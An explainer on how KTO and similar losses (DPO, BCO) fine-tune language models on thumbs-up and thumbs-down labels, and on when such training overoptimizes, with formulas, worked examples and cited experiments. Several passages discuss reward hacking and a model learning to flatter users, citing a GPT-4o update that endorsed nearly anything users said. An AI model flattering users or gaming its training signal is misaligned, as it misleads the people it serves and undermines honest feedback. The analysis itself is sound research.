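# Overoptimization when language models are trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels with KTO and similar losses

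## What is KTO, and what would it mean for it to overoptimize?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on single outputs that people have marked as good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an alternative to training on comparisons between outputs, and reported that it matched or beat the standard comparison-based method on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Overoptimization occurs when further training keeps improving the quantity being optimized but makes the outputs worse. Researchers have measured it carefully for methods that use a separate reward model, and to some extent for methods that learn directly from comparisons, but there is less evidence for KTO. Overoptimization also needs to be defined carefully for KTO, because the method has no separate score that could rise while the quality of the outputs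 falls.

### One thumb, or a choice between two

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia, gets the answer "Sydney" and clicks thumbs-down. The log now contains a prompt, one output and a binary label, which is an example of unpaired binary feedback. A paired comparison would contain two outputs for the same prompt, say "Sydney" and "Canberra", and a label for the one the rater preferred. That label ranks the outputs without establishing whether either is good. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether the rater found a single output good enough, and raters may differ in how good an output must be to get a thumbs-up.

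Deployed products rarely yield pairs of responses to the same input, one chosen and one rejected. *ToolRec* (2026), a paper on recommending queries to users of on-device assistants, chose KTO because such pairs are impractical to collect from live use, whereas each recommendation either gets a click or does not. Academic datasets mostly consist of pairs. To train KTO on them, Ethayarajh and colleagues treated the winner of each pair as desirable (thumbs-up) and the loser as undesirable (thumbs-down). They call this assumption naive. It matters for interpreting their results because the loser of a pair may be a perfectly acceptable answer.

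### How far the model has moved

Training usually starts from a checkpoint that already answers questions tolerably. A frozen copy of that checkpoint serves as the reference model, and two quantities record how far the model in training has moved away from it. The implied reward of an output, written r, is the logarithm of the probability the trained model gives the output divided by the probability the reference model gives it. KL divergence is the average of r over the outputs that the trained model itself produces. With invented numbers for the Australian question:

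| Output | Reference model | Trained model | Implied reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| All other answers, each unchanged | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The KL divergence is 0.70 × 0.34 + 0.10 × (−1.10) + 0.20 × 0, or about 0.13 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so an output with an implied reward of one nat has become about 2.7 times as likely. An answer's implied reward is the sum of the implied rewards of its words, so a long answer can gain or lose many nats even if no single word's probability has changed much.

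The word "reward" misleads a little here, since nothing in r measures quality. It comes from the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high score from it, minus a penalty of beta times the KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to that problem. In the best possible model, the reward of an output equals beta times r, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two outputs to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in a comparison, and the reward model becomes unnecessary. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$:

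$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The loss falls as the gap between the two implied rewards widens. In the example above, the gap is 1.44 nats, and with beta at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 at the start of training to 0.624.

### The KTO loss, term by term

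With a single thumb there is no second output to subtract. KTO subtracts a baseline instead, the reference point $z_0$. The loss on one example is

$$\lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,(r - z_0))\big] \quad \text{for a desirable output,}$$

$$\lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,(z_0 - r))\big] \quad \text{for an undesirable one,}$$

and training minimises the average over the dataset. (Some papers, *SLIME* (2026) among them, write the second line as $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$, which is the same thing.) For a desirable output the loss falls as r climbs above the reference point; for an undesirable output it falls as r sinks below it.

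KTO's value function uses a logistic curve in place of the one from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. Kahneman and Tversky used a power function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found numerically unstable in training. The logistic function keeps the general shape but flattens out completely at both ends. An example whose implied reward is far from the reference point in either direction therefore has little further influence on training, an effect called saturation.

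KTO's reference point, $z_0$, is in theory the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model on a given prompt. This is also the average implied reward of the model's own outputs, so a desirable output counts as a gain only when its implied reward exceeds that average. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. In practice, KTO takes a small batch of examples, matches each prompt with the output that belongs to the next prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. The training step treats $z_0$ as a constant, not as a quantity to minimize. Including it does seem to improve results. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed it at zero while training a 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell from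 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

**Beta** multiplies the distance from the reference point, so it sets how quickly an example saturates. At the default beta of 0.1, a desirable output 20 nats above $z_0$ still has a loss of 0.12, which training can reduce by making the output more likely. At 0.5, the loss is about 0.00005. Lower values therefore permit more drift. DPO's beta comes from an explicit penalty on KL divergence, whereas KTO's is a parameter of the curve, and Ethayarajh and colleagues claim only that it has a similar effect in practice.

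The **class weights** $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ multiply the loss on desirable and undesirable outputs. Both default to 1, and developers change them mainly when one label is much rarer than the other.

In the Australian example, with default settings and the exact KL divergence as the reference point, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.495 for "Canberra" and to 0.469 for "Sydney".

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is closely related to KTO and uses the same kind of data. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. BCO sets its reference point halfway between the average implied rewards of the desirable and undesirable outputs. It also takes the negative logarithm of the logistic function, as DPO does. The formula implies that when the model gets an example badly wrong, the loss saturates under KTO but not under BCO.

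### What counts as overoptimization

The standard definition of overoptimization comes from work with separate reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how much damage results from optimizing an imperfect score too hard. Human labels were too expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in their place, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants that describe the early gains and how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them.

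How far a model can drift before it overoptimizes depends on how much it can learn from the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for reward models trained on M comparisons and confirmed its shape in experiments. The achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or log M, whichever is smaller. They recommend a KL budget that grows in step with log M, so ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats. That figure shouldn't be applied to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which are a different kind of data, but it gives an idea of how slowly the acceptable drift may grow as labels are added.

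Neither KTO nor DPO has a proxy model whose score an experimenter could plot against the truth. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues ended their DPO paper by asking how overoptimization would show up in DPO, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. They instead measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to those in the dataset, and plotted this win rate against KL divergence. They tested DPO and two other paired losses, IPO and SLiC, but not KTO. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues' gold score had. They also checked whether training statistics could warn of the decline, but among models of the same size, neither the loss nor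 the accuracy with which the implied reward ranked pairs of outputs had any clear relation to the win rate.

For KTO, overoptimization means that output quality, as rated by a judge who did not supply the training labels, falls while the KTO loss keeps improving, or while KL divergence or training time keeps growing. Such judges have faults too. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 with a simple prompt favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When Ethayarajh and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 assess KTO outputs, the two agreed on 68.7% of individual judgements. If a model starts padding its outputs, a judge that favours longer text could miss the decline in quality.

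KL divergence is also a measure to use with caution when judging how much a model has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased it far more than picking the best of many samples did, for similar gains, and they advise against using it to compare methods. KTO and DPO models at the same KL divergence may therefore have undergone different amounts of optimization.

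### Three things that resemble it

The concept closest to overoptimization is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and agrees less well with fresh labels from the same raters. Overoptimization can happen without memorisation. In the experiments on DPO, IPO and SLiC, most runs with a loose limit on drift reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, before the model had seen any example twice.

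Underfitting also produces a disappointing model, but because the model has learned too little from training. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO is prone to underfitting because saturation can make it neglect hard but important examples. They suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data. Both changes let the model drift further, so a developer who mistakes overoptimization for underfitting and makes them will worsen the problem. Developers can't distinguish the two from a single test score at the end of training, but they can by comparing scores from several checkpoints. An underfitted model's quality is still rising or never rose much, whereas an overoptimized model was better earlier.

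The third case is harder to separate from overoptimization, because the model has learned its labels correctly. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those labels should learn to flatter them. An outside judge will still see quality fall as training proceeds, and the curve may look just like overoptimization. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training with human feedback, that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The episode is not evidence about KTO, but feedback can go wrong in this way under any loss.

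Labels can mislead for reasons other than flattery. Ma and colleagues wanted to adapt a model to one user, and considered labelling that user's writing as desirable and other users' writing as undesirable. Those labels would penalise everything the users have in common, including basic competence at the task, so they had to correct for this. Changing beta would not fix such labels, although a cautious setting would limit the harm.

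One way to tell whether a fault lies in the loss or the labels is to imagine that the labels are perfect. If quality would still fall with more training, the fault is in the loss, either in how it moves probability between outputs or in how weakly it restrains drift. The labels are at fault if a model that earned a thumbs-up every time would still be a bad model. The two faults can compound, as when raters slightly favour long answers and training exaggerates that preference. Anyone claiming that KTO overoptimizes, or resists overoptimization, has to consider separately what the loss does to the model and what the labels reward.

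## What limits how far KTO moves a model from its reference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback subtracts a penalty that grows with KL divergence from the reference model, so at some point further drift adds more to the penalty than to the reward. The KTO loss has no such term, only saturation and the reference point. The formulas imply that saturation slows the drift without stopping it, and that the reference point changes which examples count most but doesn't pull the model back, though the KTO paper at one point describes it as a KL penalty. How far a model drifts therefore depends heavily on choices outside the loss, above all the learning rate and the length of training.

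### How hard each example pushes

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues write the contribution of one example as a product of two factors. One is the gradient of the output's log probability, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that output more likely. The other is a weight that sets the size of the push:

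$$w = \lambda\,\beta\,s\,(1-s), \qquad s = \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,(r - z_0)$$

Here λ is the class weight for the example's label. The formula follows from the loss by the chain rule, because the logistic function has slope s(1 − s) and u changes by beta when r changes by one nat. The label alone determines the direction of the push, which is up for a desirable output and down for an undesirable one. The implied reward affects only the size, so a desirable output that is already far more likely than under the reference model still gets pushed up, if only slightly.

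The weight is largest, at beta/4, when r equals the reference point. It falls off equally on both sides. With class weights of 1:

| Distance of r from z0 | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.00250 | 0.0250 | 0.125 |
| 20 nats | 0.00248 | 0.0105 | 0.00002 |
| 50 nats | 0.00235 | 0.0007 | under 10⁻¹¹ |

The weight drops to half its maximum at a distance of about 1.76/beta nats. That is 18 nats at the default beta of 0.1, 176 nats at 0.01 and 3.5 nats at 0.5.

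DPO gives much more weight than KTO to examples the model gets very wrong. Its weight is β(1 − σ(βg)), where g is the implied reward of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a pair in which the rejected output is 50 nats ahead has a weight of 0.099, close to the maximum of 0.1. A desirable output 50 nats below KTO's reference point has a weight of 0.0007, about 150 times smaller. KTO therefore learns little from very hard examples, which explains the risk of underfitting but may also protect it from wrong labels. On examples the model already gets right, the two losses have nearly the same weights. When the preferred output is 50 nats ahead, DPO's weight is also 0.0007. If overoptimization comes from training further on what the model has already learned, saturation gives KTO little advantage over DPO.

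KTO's gradient shrinks as a desirable output moves well past the reference point, but training can still move the model a long way. Suppose one desirable output is trained alone by plain gradient descent, with a fixed reference point and a log-probability gradient of constant size. Once the output is well past the reference point, its implied reward grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3/beta nats, which is 23 nats at beta 0.1 and 230 at beta 0.01. This is a derivation for an artificially simple case, not a measurement, but it shows how strongly beta affects the pace.

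The optimizer can further weaken the limiting effect of saturation. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. If all the examples saturate together, the gradients shrink, but so does the number they are divided by, so the steps shrink less than the gradients do. Saturation then mainly affects how much each example counts relative to the others. This too is an inference from how the optimizer works, and the size of the effect will vary between runs.

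Length matters because an output's implied reward is a sum over its words. If training raises each word's log-probability by 0.1 nats, a 200-word answer gains 20 nats of log-probability and loses more than half its weight, while a 10-word answer gains one nat and keeps nearly all of its weight. But the longer answer's log-probability gradient is also a sum over more words, so its total effect may still be as large or larger.

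### Where the loss would come to rest

Suppose that many raters label the same output and a fraction p of them give it a thumbs-up. With both class weights at 1 and the reference point held fixed, the expected loss is

$$p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,s \;=\; p + (1-2p)\,s$$

This is a straight line in s. If p is above one half, the loss falls all the way to s = 1, which s reaches only when r is infinite. If p is below one half, the loss is lowest at s = 0, where r is minus infinity. Training therefore pushes r toward infinity for an output that 51% of raters like, just as it does for one that 99% like. At the same value of s, the push is 49 times as strong at 99% as at 51%, so the more popular output will move faster, but the loss has no minimum at a finite r for either.

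With a logarithmic loss such as BCO's, the degree of agreement among raters limits how far the model should move. The loss is −log s for a thumbs-up and −log(1 − s) for a thumbs-down, where s is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The expected loss is lowest when s equals p, the share of raters who like the output. With beta at 0.1, the best implied reward is 0.4 nats above the reference point for an output that 51% of raters like, and 46 nats above it for one that 99% like.

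This difference disappears if the raters are unanimous, because when p = 1 the logarithmic loss also keeps falling as r rises. A feedback log usually holds only one label for each output, which makes p either 0 or 1 for that output. But a model can't adjust every output separately. If it has learned to open answers by praising the question, training will tend to raise or lower the probability of all such answers together. To the extent that it does, the derivation applies to the whole group, with p as the group's thumbs-up rate. A bare majority of thumbs-up is then enough for KTO to keep making the habit more likely.

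Ethayarajh and colleagues obtain the same straight line in a proof about two outputs over which raters disagree. They use it to show that, with equal class weights, KTO's update always favours the output that the majority prefers, which they count as an advantage of KTO. The optimal DPO model may still produce the minority's choice more often, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. In the same proof, however, DPO has a resting point, at which the implied rewards of the two outputs differ by log(p/(1 − p))/β. By the same algebra, KTO has no resting point, because the majority's output keeps gaining however narrow the majority is.

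Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more general version in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They hold z0 constant and find the model that minimises each loss. Their result depends on R, an output's probability in the desirable data divided by its probability in the undesirable data. The best model under KTO multiplies the reference model's probability by infinity where R is above 1 and by zero where R is below 1, before rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. Under BCO the multiplier is $R^{1/\beta}$, which is finite. With equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels in the data, an output with a thumbs-up rate of 51% gets a BCO multiplier of about 1.5 at beta 0.1.

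Beta has no effect on the KTO multiplier, because zero and infinity don't change when raised to the power 1/β. Haldar and colleagues write that a very large beta brings all the methods in their theorem back to the reference model, but their formula supports this only for BCO, not for KTO at any finite beta. A higher beta makes KTO examples saturate sooner, which can reduce how far the model moves in a given amount of training, but it doesn't create a stopping point.

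The proof lets the implied reward r take any value, but a real model's probabilities must add up to one, so r can never exceed the negative logarithm of the output's reference probability. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of $e^{-60}$, that answer's reward can rise to at most 60 nats, and by then the model gives no other answer to that prompt. This upper limit exists under any loss and is far too high to be a safeguard. The implied reward of an undesirable output has no lower limit. The theorem doesn't show whether KTO-trained models get near these extremes in practice. Haldar and colleagues' experiments don't show this either, because they measured resistance to jailbreaks and how clearly the models separated safe from harmful prompts internally, not drift from the reference.

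### What the reference point does

The derivations so far hold the reference point fixed, but it moves during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on this movement in their intuitive account of KTO. They write that if the model raises the reward of a desirable example "in a blunt manner", the KL penalty rises too and the model makes no progress, so it has to learn exactly what makes the output desirable.

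The KTO loss depends on r − z0, so if both rise by 20 nats, the loss on a desirable output doesn't change. But KTO passes no gradient through z0, so no training step moves the model back towards the reference in order to lower z0. A higher z0 only changes how heavily each example's gradient is weighted.

Take a desirable output with r = 30, at beta 0.1. Its weight is about 0.0045 when z0 is 0. If z0 rises to 20, the weight rises to 0.020, and the next step pushes the output's probability up more than four times as hard. For an undesirable output with r = −30, the same change cuts the weight from 0.0045 to 0.0007. Drift that raises z0 therefore renews the push on desirable outputs that had saturated, and further weakens the push on undesirable outputs that were already well below the reference point. A real KL penalty would instead reduce the probability of outputs that had become too likely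 relative to the reference model. Elsewhere in their paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues describe z0 more accurately, writing that it exists "purely to control the loss saturation".

Letting a gradient through z0 wouldn't make it a consistent penalty on drift either. A lower z0 reduces the loss on desirable outputs but increases it on undesirable ones, so the gradient through z0 from undesirable outputs would push the model further from its reference.

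The undesirable examples oppose changes that affect good and bad outputs alike. Suppose a change in style makes desirable and undesirable outputs more likely by the same amount. With balanced data and equal class weights, the upward and downward pushes cancel, leaving only changes that distinguish good outputs from bad ones. This would also happen with z0 fixed at zero. The cancellation doesn't stop the model from learning a trait that is more common among the desirable outputs, such as greater length, even if raters didn't care about it.

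The batch estimate that KTO uses in practice is, besides, only loosely related to KL divergence, because it relies on answers to other prompts, such as "Canberra" offered in reply to a request for a soup recipe. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose mismatched outputs because people often select labelled outputs for being especially good or bad, which would give them unusually large implied rewards when matched with their own prompts. (Haldar and colleagues define the estimate with matched outputs, so the two papers don't describe quite the same procedure.)

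The estimate can be too low. A model may learn to make undesirable outputs less likely after any prompt, even an unrelated one, which lowers the average, possibly to the floor of zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect the estimate to approach zero quickly if the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the desirable outputs. They say developers can then set z0 to zero without computing it, but they consider the estimate necessary in other setups.

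Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for the KTO code in its TRL library, lists a logged quantity called "kl". This is the same batch estimate, and it could stay near zero while the model's actual KL divergence grows. Hugging Face also warns that the estimate is poor if the model processes only a few examples at a time, even when the developer combines many such groups into one update, and recommends processing at least four together. To get a trustworthy figure, a developer monitoring a training run has to sample answers from the model being trained, which is the slow computation that KTO avoids.

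*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the original form of the loss and also defines the reference point as a KL divergence. But training can help even when the reference point doesn't resemble a KL divergence. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to models that generate text by refining a whole sequence in parallel. Such models don't provide exact output probabilities, so the researchers approximated the implied rewards and used their average over the labelled outputs in each batch as the reference point. The trained models achieved adjusted win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two datasets against the 8-billion-parameter model they started from, according to an automatic judge.

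Jindal and colleagues chose the batch average as the reference point partly to keep examples on the steep part of the logistic curve, where they don't saturate. If every implied reward rises by 30 nats, the reference point also rises by 30 nats, and the examples' weights don't change. Examples saturate only if the gap between their rewards widens. Using the batch average makes training steadier, but it also removes any restraint that saturation would have placed on a drift common to all outputs.

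### Changing parts of the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested their design by changing parts of it and retraining. They started from Zephyr-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. The scores below cover GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
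|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO, beta 0.1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 58.5 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Logarithmic value function | 58.3 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear value function | 57.3 | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model, λ_D at 1.75 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Beta 0.01 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Beta 0.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 51.8 |

The model still beat its starting point on both GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard when the reference point was fixed at zero, so estimating z0 helps KTO but isn't essential. The scores can't show whether z0 restrains drift, because Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't report KL divergence for these versions, and a better weighting of the examples would explain the gain from estimating z0 equally well.

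The version of KTO with a linear value function comes closest to testing saturation. Every example keeps the same weight however far its implied reward has moved, and z0 drops out of the gradient. With this version, BIG-Bench Hard collapsed to 6.1 while MMLU stayed at its starting level, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

The result suggests that saturation keeps KTO from badly damaging a model, but the collapse was surprisingly narrow. On GSM8K, which also requires several steps of reasoning, the linear version scored 3 points above the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares open-ended answers, its win rate was 10.3%, up from 6.4% for the starting model. A model that had deteriorated generally would not have achieved these scores. It may have stopped giving BIG-Bench Hard answers in the form the test required, but the paper doesn't diagnose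 the failure. The linear function also makes every example's weight at least four times the maximum under standard KTO, so the experiment increased the weights as well as removing saturation.

The logarithmic version's results count against the expectation that a loss with a finite optimum works better. It scored 11.0 points below standard KTO on GSM8K, and on BIG-Bench Hard it fell below the starting model. A likely reason is that it keeps pushing hard on badly wrong examples, as DPO does. One pass over the data may also be too short for standard KTO's lack of a finite optimum to matter. The logarithmic version did better on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 36.6 compared with 31.2 for standard KTO and 36.3 for the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues give one score per version, without error bars, so differences of a point or two in this table shouldn't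 carry much weight.

### Beta, learning rate and epochs

The loss has no stopping point, so the developer's settings largely determine how far the model moves. Beta is the setting most often described as controlling drift. Ethayarajh and colleagues provide some evidence for this from an experiment in which they ran KTO on desirable outputs only, the same data that supervised fine-tuning would use. KTO scored 1.5 on GSM8K at beta 0.01, close to the 1.0 from supervised fine-tuning, and 12.5 at beta 0.1. They explain that a model trained with a small beta is less bound to its reference. The effect of beta is less regular in the table above, where the lowest setting did best on GSM8K but the highest did better than the lowest on BIG-Bench Hard.

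Their recommended beta is broadly higher when the reference model has more worth preserving. They suggest 0.1 to 0.5 when the reference model is already very good, for instance because it has been through alignment training, and 0.01 to 0.1 when it has already been fine-tuned on the same data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results were more sensitive to the learning rate, which scales every step, than to any other setting. They put the best rate for KTO at 2 to 10 times that for DPO, because KTO's implied rewards, measured against the reference point, tend to be much smaller. For 8-billion-parameter models, they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's default. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO itself caught on only after developers had worked out the right data and settings, including "surprisingly low learning rates".

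Hugging Face advises in its documentation that the learning rate should typically not exceed 10⁻⁶ for most models at a beta of 0.1, which is a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for the same beta. To compare KTO fairly with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate in their experiments unless they stated otherwise. Many of the results that established KTO's reputation therefore come from training at a lower rate than they recommend, and a developer who uses the recommended rate can't assume that the model will stay as close to its reference.

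A lower beta and more epochs (passes through the data), which are recommended for underfitting, also let the model move further from its reference. Cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the distance at which an example loses half its weight from 18 nats to 176, and each extra epoch pushes the same outputs again. Hugging Face prefers extra epochs to a learning rate outside its recommended range, even for small datasets, but adds that the rate should come down as beta does. This precaution is sensible because a lower beta reduces every example's weight, but AdamW's rescaling cancels much of that reduction. The model can then move almost as fast as before, and saturation sets in much later.

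By default, Hugging Face's code lowers the learning rate linearly to zero by the last step, so the model stops changing then even if the loss could still fall. Doubling the number of epochs also stretches this schedule, which keeps the learning rate high for longer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when the learning rate is too high, training logs show the implied rewards of both desirable and undesirable outputs declining. Ideally, only the rewards of undesirable outputs should decline. A flat average reward for desirable outputs isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a reference model that has already learned from good examples is hard to improve on. But if both averages are falling, the model is giving less probability to the answers people liked as well as to those they disliked, and that probability must be going to other outputs.

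## Where does the probability taken from rejected outputs go?

A model's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training makes one answer less likely, other answers must gain what it loses. Ideally, good answers would gain it, but the labels cover very few of the possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of just 20 pieces, and a feedback log may contain only one of them for a given prompt. Neither KTO nor DPO computes a gradient from the unlabelled outputs, so their probabilities change only as a side effect of training on the labelled ones.

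### What one thumbs-down does

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A user gives B a thumbs-down, and nobody has rated A or C. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results. If training could adjust the three scores separately, a gradient step of size one against B would lower B's score by 0.8 and raise the scores of A and C by 0.2 and 0.6, because each unlabelled output gains score in proportion to the probability it already has. The new probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.17, 0.06 and 0.77.

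C has gained more than B lost, and A has become less likely although nobody rejected it. Researchers call this a squeezing effect. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) lists it among the proposed explanations for why DPO often makes preferred outputs less likely along with rejected ones.

Whether the squeeze does harm depends on what C is. In the earlier question about Australia, a thumbs-down on "Sydney" would mostly raise the probability of "Canberra", which was already likely under the reference model. If the most likely alternative is another wrong answer, that answer's probability rises instead.

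In a real model the outputs also share parameters, so lowering the probability of B affects everything that resembles B. *SLIME* adds that rejected outputs are often fluent and partly correct, and that suppressing them strongly can damage grammar and reasoning that good outputs also need. Its experiments cover DPO and SimPO (a paired loss without a reference model), but not KTO.

### Why paired losses have so many solutions

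DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected outputs. If the log-probability of both outputs falls by ten nats, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability must go to other outputs. Guo and colleagues call this weakness "likelihood underdetermination". Rafailov and colleagues had already shown how many solutions the loss allows, in their study of overoptimization under paired losses.

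They start by writing the implied rewards of every possible pair of prompt and output as one long vector. Each comparison in the data becomes a row of a matrix, with +1 in the column of the preferred output, −1 in the column of the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a row by the vector gives the reward gap for that comparison, and the loss depends on the vector only through these gaps. Since the matrix has far fewer rows than columns, the vector can change in many ways without changing any gap. These changes make up the matrix's null space.

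The proposition requires that at least one of these harmless changes involve only outputs in the data, and that every prompt have some output that isn't in the data. Starting from a model that minimises the loss, such a change can make some labelled outputs less likely, and the probability they lose can move to an unseen output. The loss stays at its minimum, so there are infinitely many minima in which the model gives more probability to an output nobody rated.

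The condition about unseen outputs almost always holds. Rafailov and colleagues consider the other condition harder to meet, but show that conflicting labels are enough to meet it. Suppose one rater prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has rated y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any model that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a model that gives the three outputs probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and one that gives them (0, 0, 1), which always produces the unrated output.

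Bad minima exist, but training may not reach one. In the three-output case, with separately adjustable scores, a DPO step that favours A over B raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. If A's and B's scores each move by one, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49, so C, the unlabelled output, loses probability. DPO moves probability to unseen outputs only if something pushes A down as well.

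Guo and colleagues mention two possible explanations from other researchers. The model may represent A and B so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other, or training may change the two probabilities at different rates. They add forgetting as their own explanation. A fine-tuned model gives both outputs far more probability than it gives meaningless text, and this advantage tends to shrink as training continues. Once the gap between A and B is wide enough, the DPO loss does almost nothing to restore that advantage.

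### Two policies that DPO scores equally

KTO compares each labelled output with the reference point z0, not with another output. In the matrix picture, each KTO example has a single non-zero entry, so with z0 fixed, any change in a labelled output's implied reward changes the loss on that example. The proposition about paired losses therefore doesn't apply directly to KTO.

Suppose output A has a thumbs-up, output B has a thumbs-down, and output C has no label. One trained model moves most of the probability to A, and another moves nearly all of it to C. The losses below are hand calculations with class weights of 1 and the reference point at zero. Each KTO figure is the sum of the losses on A and B.

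| | Reference model | A-heavy model | C-heavy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.009, 0.0001, 0.9909 |
| Implied reward of A | 0 | 1.50 | −3.10 |
| Implied reward of B | 0 | −3.00 | −7.60 |
| Gap between A and B | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| DPO loss, beta 1 | 0.693 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| KTO loss, beta 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| KTO loss, beta 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.888 | 0.896 |

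A is 90 times as likely as B in both trained models, so DPO gives them the same loss. KTO at beta 1 gives the A-heavy model a much lower loss. In the C-heavy model, the loss on B is almost zero, but the loss on A is 0.957 because A, which people liked, has become 22 times less likely. If the reference point is set to each model's exact KL divergence instead of zero, the losses are 0.43 for the A-heavy model and 0.97 for the C-heavy model, so the ranking stays the same.

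More generally, the KTO loss for a given gap is lowest when the desirable output is as far above the reference point as the undesirable output is below it. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that a rise in the likelihood of preferred outputs is built into KTO but not guaranteed under DPO. The reference point is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so a loss that pushes the implied reward of desirable outputs above it also pushes that reward above zero.

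This advantage is weaker at the default beta of 0.1, where the two KTO losses differ by less than 0.01 (last row of the table). The logistic curve is almost straight near its centre, so when beta times the implied rewards is small, the combined loss on A and B is roughly 1 − (β/4)(r_A − r_B). Like DPO's loss, this depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The A-heavy model gets a lower KTO loss only because the curve bends away from a straight line.

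Long outputs reach the bend more easily because their implied rewards can be tens of nats. A beta of 0.1 would give the same 0.23 and 0.96 if every implied reward in the table were ten times larger, and a beta of 0.01 would do so if they were a hundred times larger. A low beta therefore also weakens KTO's control over which outputs gain probability.

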